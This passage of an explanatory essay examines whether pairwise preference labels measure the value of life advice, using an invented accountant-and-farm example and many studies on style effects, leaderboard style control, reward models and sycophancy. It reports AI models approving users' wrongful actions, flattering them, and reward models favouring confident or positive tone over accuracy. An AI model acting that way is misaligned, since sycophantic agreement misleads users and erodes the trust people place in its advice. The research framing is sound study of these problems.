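| Agreeable only | Polished only | −0.5 | 38% |

Half the difference between the last two rows is 0.2, so polish outweighs agreeableness by 0.2. Since the two effects add up to 1.8, the effect of polish is 1.0 and the effect of agreeableness is 0.8. Researchers call an arrangement like this a crossed design because each feature appears in combination with every other.

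A developer who has only the first row can't do any of this, however many raters take part. With 100 raters, the share would be 82%, give or take about eight percentage points. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to less than one point, but both samples estimate the same total of 1.5. That total could come entirely from style, or entirely from a firm belief that staying is better. Raters could also believe even more firmly that leaving is better (2.0) but be swayed by style (3.5) to prefer the response that recommends staying.

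In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state formally that comparison data encode the probability that people prefer one response to another in a given context, however that probability arose. Separating the causes of that preference requires what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call latent positivity, where every combination of the features that influence raters has some chance of appearing. If the polished response always recommends staying, no number of labels will separate the effect of the polish from the effect of the recommendation.

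Real influences may not simply add together. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) tested a chatbot that discussed self-driving cars, varying independently whether it adapted to the participant's opinion and whether its manner was complimentary or neutral. Participants found the neutral chatbot more authentic when it adapted to them (4.09 against 3.71), but found the complimentary one less authentic when it adapted (3.55 against 4.03).

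Swapping styles still works in such a case, but it gives an average of the option's effects among polished and plain responses. An average of −0.3 could come from an effect of +0.3 among polished responses and −0.9 among plain ones. A careful experimenter would therefore also compare responses that match in style.

Agreement raises a further difficulty because it depends partly on which option a response recommends. The accountant wrote warmly about the farm, so a response that recommends leaving agrees with her however coldly it is worded. Rewriting the responses cannot remove this agreement. The experimenter would also have to rewrite her message so that she writes warmly about the office in half the trials.

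### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have independently varied the life option a response recommends and the quality of its writing, then asked people which response they prefer. If the option's effect were −0.3, about 350 people comparing responses of matched style would usually be enough to detect it.

The closest study, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), varied the recommended option and the reasons for it separately. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas, including whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For a participant who ranked security above independence, one adviser recommended keeping the job for the sake of security, another recommended keeping it for the sake of independence, and the third recommended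 the residency for the sake of security.

Participants then chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the third kind, which shared their values but recommended the other option, 40% of the time. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their option 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their option 29% of the time. The two advisers that recommended the option favored by the participant's values therefore got 60% of the choices together, compared with the 67% expected from random picking.

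Park and colleagues suggest that participants made those choices because people who ask for advice often want to hear a good case for the alternative. This is more plausible than the conclusion that people slightly prefer to act against their own values, which would follow from reading the choices as votes for options. When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, some of which involved acting on their behalf, they no longer preferred the dissenting adviser to the fully matching one.

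The experiment is a limited guide to labels. Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favored option from the questionnaire, and some participants may have favored the other option. The researchers also didn't vary how well the replies were written.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the style of the advice but kept the facts, the core reasoning and the direction of the recommendation the same. Ratings of the advice changed with the style, including how willing people were to rely on it. Because the recommendation never changed, the experiment can't show whether style matters more or less than the recommended option. The chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead had the same instructions about tone and formatting but different instructions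 about whether to agree with the user.

### What remains after the swap

If someone ran the full experiment and found the −0.3, the result would show that raters favor the response that recommends leaving when style is held equal, but not that they believe leaving would be good for the accountant.

Tan and colleagues note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. A rater may pick the leave response out of a taste for country life, or the stay response after guessing that the company approves of caution. The −0.3 could therefore be a sum of its own:

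−0.5 (taste) + 0.3 (guessed approval) − 0.1 (belief about her good) = −0.3

In this case the belief, which is the only part that concerns the accountant, contributes the least.

Changing the facts would help to separate these explanations. If the accountant adds that she hates mud and early mornings, a rater who is thinking about her good should move towards staying, while one who is daydreaming about a farm has no reason to. Telling half the raters that the company has no view about caution would test whether raters are choosing what they guess the company approves of. Asking raters directly which option they think is better for her is simpler, but a rater who has just marked the leave response as better may say "leaving" only to be consistent.

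Even a sincere belief might be wrong, because the rater has read only one message.

### The argument step by step

These points combine into an argument about labels on prompts that concern how to live:

1. A label records which of two responses a rater marked as better. It doesn't record why.
2. In ordinary preference data, the recommended option varies together with other features that influence raters, such as polish and agreement with the user.
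3. So no number of labels on the same pair can show how much the option contributed to the choice.
4. If an experiment isolates the option's contribution, that contribution may still come from taste or guessed approval, and not from a belief about what would be good for the user.
5. Labels measure the value of an option only if they depend on such a belief, and only if the belief is a reasonably good guide to the value.
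6. So labels on these prompts do not, by themselves, measure the value of life options.

The first step is close to a definition. The second step is a claim about how companies collect data, and a company could make it false by using a crossed design. The fourth step is only a possibility, so the words "by themselves" are necessary in the conclusion.

The fifth step is the most open to dispute, because measuring something doesn't require beliefs, as a thermometer shows. Raters' taste for farms could happen to match what is good for the people who ask about farms, and their labels would then track value without any belief being involved. But relying on that match would require comparing the labels with how those people's lives turned out, which can't be done when the labels are collected within minutes of the question.

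The argument allows that labels may be weak evidence. It doesn't assume that raters ignore what is good for the accountant, or that most of them choose on style. A critic who wants to use labels as measurements has to show that, for a particular set of labels, the recommended option influenced raters' choices, and for the right reason.

### Good writing as a sign of good thinking

A defender of preference labels might say that good writing is evidence of good advice. Someone who has thought carefully about the pension and the sister's salary can usually explain them clearly, and a muddled answer often comes from confused thinking. A rater with little time might sensibly trust the clearer response.

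This argument has some force with human writers but much less with language models, which can write a fluent case for either side. To make their materials, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write four confident replies to each dilemma, one for each combination of two options and two values. Human annotators who didn't know the intended answers identified the recommendation and the value at least 85% of the time. If one model can argue equally clearly for the job and for the residency, the clarity of a reply doesn't indicate which option is better.

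*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared eight rhetorical styles in a fact-checking task and found that the styles users preferred consistently differed from the ones that made them most accurate. Advice about a farm is a different task, and a clear answer may well help the accountant think. That is a reason to call the answer good, but it applies equally to a clear answer that recommends the other option.

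### Raters who weigh the advice anyway

Another reply is that raters can't help weighing the advice. Someone who thinks the farm is a terrible idea will find it hard to admire a response that recommends it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) offers some support from an experiment on self-diagnosis with a talking AI. Participants heard one voice as much warmer and more human than the other. The voice didn't measurably affect their susceptibility to confirmation bias, but the direction of the recommendation did.

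This is consistent with the argument, since the −0.3 in the example represents the raters' weighing of the advice. Even so, 82% of them mark the stay response as better. People may also weigh advice by whether it fits what they already think, which is a poor guide to how a stranger should live.

The way an AI argues can also change people's opinions of the options without detectably changing their opinions of the response. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. Tailoring had no detectable effect on how participants rated the quality or correctness of the advice, or on how much they trusted the AI.

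People whose initial ranking of the stocks was further from the AI's moved further towards it, but rated its advice as *less* correct. The study concerned stocks rather than how to live, and participants rated advice rather than choosing between two responses. Still, the ratings alone would not have shown the change in what people thought of the options.

### More varied data

The most technical objection is that real datasets contain many pairs. Across 40,000 comparisons, polished responses sometimes recommend staying and sometimes recommend leaving, so a statistical model can estimate how much the polish and the recommended option each influence the labels without an experiment.

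A model fitted to observed choices can sometimes predict the effect of changing a single feature. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fitted a model to language models' choices between simple items such as numbers and names, and used it to predict the results of controlled tests that changed one feature at a time. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. But the features of a number, such as whether it is a multiple of ten, are much easier to list than those of a page of advice.

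The usual correction for style is cruder. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models by clinicians, adds five features to the Bradley–Terry formula: length, headers, lists, bold text and whether the response contains citations. None of these measures whether a response flatters the reader or how clear its reasoning is. The correction can also remove too much. If more thoughtful advice tends to be longer, adjusting for length removes some of the credit for thoughtfulness.

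Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of partly correlated features. They took responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated labels from a formula that gave following instructions three times the weight of truthfulness. They then trained reward models on datasets with different correlations between the two scores. At a correlation of 0.6, the model predicted 67.8% of new labels correctly when the test examples had the same correlation, and 59.7% when they had the opposite correlation. Guessing would give 50%. The correlation in the full public dataset they drew on was 0.63.

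Questions about how to live are a small part of most datasets, and their labels can't easily be pooled because "staying" is a different feature in a question about a job than in one about a marriage. This makes it hard to get enough data to overcome an imperfect correlation, even though that is possible in principle.

Users who write their own prompts add another source of confounding, because what they want affects both what they ask and which response they prefer. Most people who ask about joining a family farm may already want to go. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version of this with two groups of labelers, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Each group saw only its own type of prompt. Every reward model they trained was right less than 55% of the time when predicting one group's preferences on the other group's prompts. They found that better model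 designs helped when the groups' prompts overlapped, but they recommend that developers change how they collect data, by deliberately varying the features of responses.

If varied data did remove the confounding, that would answer the second step of the argument but not the fourth. Even if a dataset contained every combination of style and option, its raters could still prefer living in the country.

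## Preference for a well-written response

Suppose an editor revises the response that advises the accountant to stay in her job, without changing the recommendation, the facts or the reasons. The editor could smooth the sentences, change the length, give the pension its own heading, and make the phrasing more confident or warmer. A rater who prefers the revised response must be responding to these features of the writing, because nothing else has changed.

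In practice, changing how a response is written usually changes its content too. If the editor changes "small farms often lose money" to "small farms lose money", the response sounds more confident but also makes a stronger claim, which may be false. Lengthening a response from 60 words to 300 almost always adds some reasons.

Clarity is the hardest feature to classify because it can improve the advice or just make it more appealing. If the response advising the accountant to stay in her job mentions her pension only in the middle of a long paragraph about stress, she may miss it. A heading could improve the advice by leading her to a better decision, whereas putting "You've got this!" in bold probably wouldn't. Researchers could test whether a revision adds helpful clarity or decoration by asking readers afterwards what the accountant would lose by leaving. The revision helped readers understand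 the decision if they answer more accurately than readers of the original, and it was decoration if they only like it more.

### Confident phrasing and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on tone. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 responses. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another looked for specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

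The results for factual errors, leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, were:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked an error | Hosking and colleagues marked an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. They missed these errors even though they were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because they cover only about 60 responses in each style. The cautious responses were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

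Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since people may perceive a good response as more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which may have lowered the scores of cautious responses for reasons unrelated to tone.

This matters for the accountant because the case for leaving depends partly on facts. If a response states flatly that her qualification will stay valid, a rater may be less likely to check whether her professional body requires annual training.

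Another part of the study gives reason to doubt detailed rating scales. Hosking and colleagues included decoys, which were responses a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked the decoys as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's overall impression of a response affects how they rate its particular faults. If so, asking raters separately about a response's clarity and its likely effects may not produce independent judgments.

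### Length and layout in public votes

Visitors to public comparison sites type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up such a site to compare assistants that ten AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. It won 57% when the two answers were almost equally long and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. About 12% of the questions that could be sorted by type asked for advice.

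Length was partly a sign of completeness in these votes. The lowest-rated assistant's median answer was 473 characters long, and about a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, or roughly two short sentences. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can reasonably want a fuller answer.

A much larger dataset comes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes in French. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula so that the log-odds of a vote depend on the writing as well as on the two models:

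log-odds of choosing A = (m_A − m_B) + g × (s_A − s_B)

Here m is a model's rating, s is the amount of a style feature, such as bold text, and g is the strength of that feature's association with votes. For questions about personal development and career, g for bold text was about 0.3 per standard deviation. A standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers. If two models have equal ratings and A's answer has one standard deviation more bold text, A should win 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 57%, of votes. The raters' view of the farm had an equally large effect in the invented example of confounding.

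The figure for bold text was 55% across all topics and 58% for prompts that asked for advice. Headings and lists had no clear association with votes on advice prompts. These comparisons are tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues identified advice prompts by unvalidated keyword rules and had only 2,618 votes on them. The figures are also adjusted only for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Adjusting for length and language as well lowers the all-topic figure for bold text to about 53%.

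Variety of vocabulary had a slightly stronger association, at about 54%, though it is hard to separate from content. A response about the farm that discusses lambing, tenancy and overdrafts uses more varied words than one that keeps repeating "passion" and "balance", but it is also more specific. Zilinskas and colleagues accept that their measure may pick up such topical language.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. With every adjustment included, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user had sent one message, and 3.1% higher odds when the user had sent several. Users may rely less on layout once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. But they also choose which conversations to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. If the first explanation is right, layout counts most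 for a rater who sees only the accountant's opening message.

Estimates of which features matter most differ between datasets. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large models of human preference, found that length had more influence than formatting. Huang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.22 for bold text in their first round of voting and almost exactly zero in their second. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one feature to another.

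### Correcting leaderboards for style

Leaderboards use the same formula to adjust their rankings, as MedArena did. In this practice, called style control, they estimate g from the votes and rank models by m alone. Huang and colleagues report that style control has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena's version adjusts for the same features as MedArena's correction, except citations.

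On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. The corrected order isn't necessarily more accurate, even if many people would find it more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. The raw ranking correlated with the index at 0.72 and the ranking corrected for formatting at 0.70, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models.

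Style control may be removing a bias here, or credit that well-organised answers deserve. Adjusting for length has the same problem. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that randomly vary the formatting while keeping the content the same.

How much to correct for style depends on what the votes are for. Someone choosing an assistant for daily use may want clear layout to count, while someone who wants to know whether the farm is the better option should want to remove layout's influence entirely. But even perfect style control wouldn't show whether the farm is better, because the analysis produces a rating for each *model*, averaged over recipes, code and careers. If a response that recommends leaving beats one that recommends staying, the model that wrote it moves up the leaderboard, but the analysis doesn't record which choice each response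 recommended.

### What reward models learn from the labels

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied in *SEAL* how much a reward model learns to give higher scores to good writing. They used a public OpenAssistant reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons, and an earlier version that hadn't been trained on it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in the dataset for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score with the others held constant.

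Training on the dataset reduced the reward for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81 and raised the reward for harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.81 gives a response a 69% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2.09 gives it an 89% chance. These changes are evidence that the labels record much more than good writing, though an eloquent response still had a considerable advantage over a less eloquent one that was equally helpful and harmless.

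Revel and colleagues ran a version of the editor's test in which a small language model rewrote 1% of the pairs, changing the style while keeping the meaning. The reward model matched the human label on 74% of pairs in the full dataset and 71% of the rewritten ones. Of the features they tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the response people preferred less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch from that response to the other one rose by about 13%. A gloomier version of the stay response could therefore lose to the leave response even though its reasons were the same. This effect of wording is modest, but reward models are used to train assistants.

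Training on votes can also change how assistants write. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents three days to improve their own assistants, each using the human votes on its assistant. The training made answers longer for five of the ten. The lowest-rated assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating rose sharply even after style control, so voters apparently liked more than the extra length. Another assistant's answers shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and it stayed near the top of the ratings.

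### Professionals compare advice from Reddit and from models

The most relevant evidence on personal advice comes from Kumar and colleagues. In the first of their two studies, 161 people rated replies to 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters had jobs that involve giving advice, as did the 49 people in the smaller second study. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts but note that they may not technically be. Each rater read two posts, with four unlabelled replies to each. Two replies were forum comments, the one with the most votes and one that had outscored about 90% of the others. The other two came from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

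Raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements, then ranked the four replies twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for long-term benefit. The models' replies scored higher than both human comments on all six statements and ranked higher both times. One of the six statements was a criticism, that the reply put pleasing the person ahead of being objective. At the end, raters often recognised the models' replies as AI-written, but they had still preferred them.

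The statements ask about different things. In a small follow-up, three of the researchers scored replies to 20 newer posts on the same scales, with these average results:

| Statement, shortened | What it mainly concerns | Top Reddit comment | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and thorough | The text | 4.62 | 6.35 |
| Supportive and respectful | The text | 5.03 | 6.57 |
| More pleasing than objective | The text's attitude to the reader | 3.45 | 5.03 |
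| Tailored to the person | The text and the course of action | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Likely to be effective | The course of action | 4.73 | 5.98 |
| Would ask this source again | The adviser | 4.67 | 6.33 |

GPT-4o's lead was largest for clarity (1.73 points) and smaller for likely effectiveness (1.25). This pattern would fit if the writing accounted for much of its advantage, but three raters who knew the project are a weak basis for comparing gaps of this size. Of all the study's questions, the long-term ranking was the closest to a judgment of the course of action.

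The replies to one post differed in much besides the writing. A 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, who keeps fit and wishes he could help people, asks how to fix his life. The top Reddit comment is a single sentence telling him to become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o's reply has five numbered suggestions with bold headings, from setting small goals to seeing a therapist, although its instructions were to avoid bullet points. A rater who prefers GPT-4o's reply might like the layout or the kinder tone, or might think that a man in his position shouldn't rely entirely on one career.

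Kumar and colleagues' second study comes closer to separating these. A language model edited each top comment in two ways, once using its own judgment and once following the earlier raters' suggestions, and was told to keep the original message both times. The comments averaged 113 words before editing, 317 after the first kind of edit, and 120 after the second. The long versions are the polished comments that ranked first for overall effectiveness, and the short versions ranked last.

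The long versions had more content as well as better writing. The edited reply to the 31-year-old still recommends becoming a fitness instructor, but adds that he could email a gym today, take a cheap first-aid course and run a free workout in a park. These additions make the option easier to try. A rater who ranked that version first may have been responding to the useful content, the length or both.

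### A columnist and a model

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

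These ratings are good evidence that readers find a model's advice impressive, which is what "perceived" in the title refers to, but much weaker evidence that the advice was right. Participants who rate advice as morally correct can't check it against a known answer, so they must rely on their own opinion about the dilemma, the quality of the argument, or how expert the writer sounds.

In a similar study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by university students. Participants rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the difference to the style of the language.

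Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. GPT-4 then answered 20 dilemmas from the column. Laypeople, business students and a small panel of scholars and clergy judged the advice without knowing who had written it. Those who rated advice one piece at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. The ratings differed by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance.

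Participants who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Laypeople picked it 59.6% of the time, the students 51.3% and the panel 55.5%, and only the laypeople's preference was clearly above chance. The panel made only 110 judgments in the whole study, so its figure is compatible with a substantial preference either way. Meincke and colleagues found no difference in the ratings, whereas Dillion and colleagues found a clear one, which fits the idea that style produced part of GPT-4o's lead. But the two studies used different models, dilemmas and scales, so comparing them can't show how much the imitation mattered.

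### Whether the recommendation stayed the same

Few of these studies kept the recommended course of action fixed while the writing changed:

| Study | Writing | Recommended course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Varied by instruction | Not a life option |
| Zilinskas and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Varied freely | Ignored |
| Revel and colleagues, rewriting test | Varied by rewriting | Roughly constant |
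| Kumar and colleagues, first study | Varied freely | Varied along with the writing |
| Kumar and colleagues, second study | Varied by editing | Roughly constant between edits of the same comment |
| Dillion and colleagues | Varied freely | Free to differ |
| Meincke and colleagues | Roughly matched | Free to differ |

Revel and colleagues kept the meaning fixed but tested a reward model rather than people. In the remaining study, Kumar and colleagues' second, the longer edits also added practical steps. The evidence that writing influences preferences is strong, but none of these studies cleanly estimates that influence when the question is how to live.

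### Perhaps the well-written advice was better

The professionals in Kumar and colleagues' study may have preferred the models' replies because they contained better advice. The long-term ranking supports this reading. The models' lead over the Reddit comments widened when raters thought about what would happen to the person over several months, whereas it should have narrowed if they had only liked the layout and tone. Meincke and colleagues' results also suggest that GPT-4's advice is still good when its style resembles an expert's.

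But the professionals made the long-term ranking just after scoring every reply for clarity and warmth, and the decoys in Hosking and colleagues' study suggest that an overall impression can easily influence a more specific judgment. Kumar and colleagues also did not follow anyone who took the advice.

The reply is probably right about many of these posts. A plan with a first step, an easy way to try it and something to do on bad days is usually more useful than a one-line comment. A teacher or fitness coach can recognise that without knowing much about the person.

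This is harder to extend to the accountant. People who post on r/getdisciplined have mostly decided to change and are asking how, while she is still asking whether to join the farm. If the leave response included a month-by-month plan, a draft salary agreement with her sister and a list of questions for the bank, it would be much better advice on how to join. A careful rater could prefer it for that reason, even if the accountant would be happier staying where she is.

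## Preference for an agreeable response

Suppose the accountant instead writes that she has decided to join her sister and will hand in her notice on Friday, and asks what the assistant thinks. A response can now please her simply by agreeing.

An agreeable response is pleasant to read because of how it treats the user or her plans. It might sympathise with her feelings, accept her account of the situation or approve of what she means to do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A response can protect the user's face by praising her or by avoiding blunt advice, and Cheng and colleagues call it sycophantic when it does so to excess.

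### Warmth, deserved agreement and sycophancy

One possible response is warm but disagrees. It acknowledges how much the accountant loves her sister and how tired of the office she must be, then advises her not to resign until she has seen the farm's accounts.

Another response calls her decision sensible. If she has mentioned that she worked on the farm all last summer, read three years of accounts and agreed a salary with her sister, the agreement is warranted, and inventing doubts would make the response worse. But if she has written that she hasn't asked about money and assumes the farm will match her salary, the same sentence is sycophantic. Whether the agreement is sycophantic depends on the facts of her case, and a rater knows only those she included in her message.

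It matters a little that she has already decided, but she plans to resign on Friday, so a warning can still change what she does. If she had resigned last week, a lecture about the pension would mostly upset her, and help with her first month on the farm would be more useful.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Its automated grader first classifies each claim the user makes, then classifies the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. If the accountant claims that small farms usually pay as well as accountancy, the claim is invalid and the response should correct it. If she writes that family should come before money, the grader treats this as a value, which nobody can check against evidence. One of the seven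 steps is omission, which would probably cover a response that drafts her resignation letter without mentioning the pension.

Her most important claim, that she will live better on the farm, is hard to classify because nobody can look up whether it is true. A fairer test is whether the response treats an open question as settled.

A response can be warm without agreeing with the user. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) scored 8,930 responses that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. They scored each response for soothing the poster, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the poster's own interpretation. Soothing and endorsement were almost uncorrelated (0.04). When Chi and colleagues instructed the model to reply as a close friend or as a therapist, it was more soothing in both roles. But it endorsed posters'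 interpretations more than it did by default when replying as a friend, and less when replying as a therapist.

Some measures of sycophancy blur this distinction. Cheng and colleagues' validation score counts any acknowledgment of feelings, and *FIGS* (2026) points out that this includes one that opens a correct and independent reply. The warm response that advises the accountant to wait would therefore count as validating. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that automated judges also sometimes wrongly counted sympathy for someone else in the story as validation of the user, so kind words about the accountant's sister could raise the score too.

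### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

The most thorough evidence that people reward approval comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts. They measured how often a model approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that took a clear side. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

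The prompts came from three sources. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models approved in 51% of cases. The models also approved of 47% of 6,560 potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. These rates leave out responses that took no clear side. On the general requests, the typical model took a side only 885 times, so the 48% figure doesn't describe most of its advice.

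The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts that the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's behavior. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed them or didn't. The table gives the estimated effect of approval on seven-point scales:

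| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

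In the real conflicts, approval raised participants' belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Approving responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants often described the models that gave them as "objective" or "fair".

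The first experiment varied approval and warmth independently. Half of the replies were friendly and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, belief in being right or willingness to repair. It affected only trust in the adviser's integrity, which depended less on approval when the reply was warm. If this holds for the accountant, a kind manner won't fully make up for telling her to wait. In the second experiment, participants rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but approval influenced participants just as much when they thought the writer was an AI.

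Participants rated one reply or one conversation and didn't choose between two, so these results are only indirect evidence about pairwise labels. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the approval may have been deserved. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have given higher ratings because they enjoy approval, because they resent disapproval, or both.

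*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests that resentment of disagreement may matter more than enjoyment of flattery. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.78 lower for respect than the ordinary model and 0.64 lower for satisfaction. The version told to flatter users did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on standard tests. But only about 50 people used each version, so the study could have missed a small gain. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and agreement together, so they can't tell which one people disliked.

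### When users want someone else to decide

Some users want the AI to decide for them as well as agree with them. The accountant might write "just tell me what to do", get a firm instruction to resign and a finished resignation letter, and press thumbs-up in relief.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe falsehoods, adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases of each form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common in areas such as relationships and lifestyle.

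Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when the text contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who appeared to have acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its value judgments gave a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant drafted, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the share stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, because most of them still held those beliefs and had no reason to complain.

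The data are only weak evidence that people like being told what to do until they try it, because the classifier often identified people who had acted on advice by the regret they expressed. A woman who sent the drafted message and was pleased with the result might not be identified as having acted on the advice.

Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that users rated whole conversations rather than single responses, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that left the decision to them. They also note that people choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may not be typical.

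The researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from progressively larger groups of these responses. The share of disempowering responses among its picks barely changed as the groups grew. That share should have risen if the model rewarded disempowerment, or fallen if it discouraged it.

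This preference model was therefore less favorable to disempowerment than one would expect from the raw thumbs-up data, but it offered little protection against it. The artificial prompts don't represent ordinary use, and the AI grader that classified the responses was inconsistent. It sometimes classified responses with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such errors could hide a modest effect.

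### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

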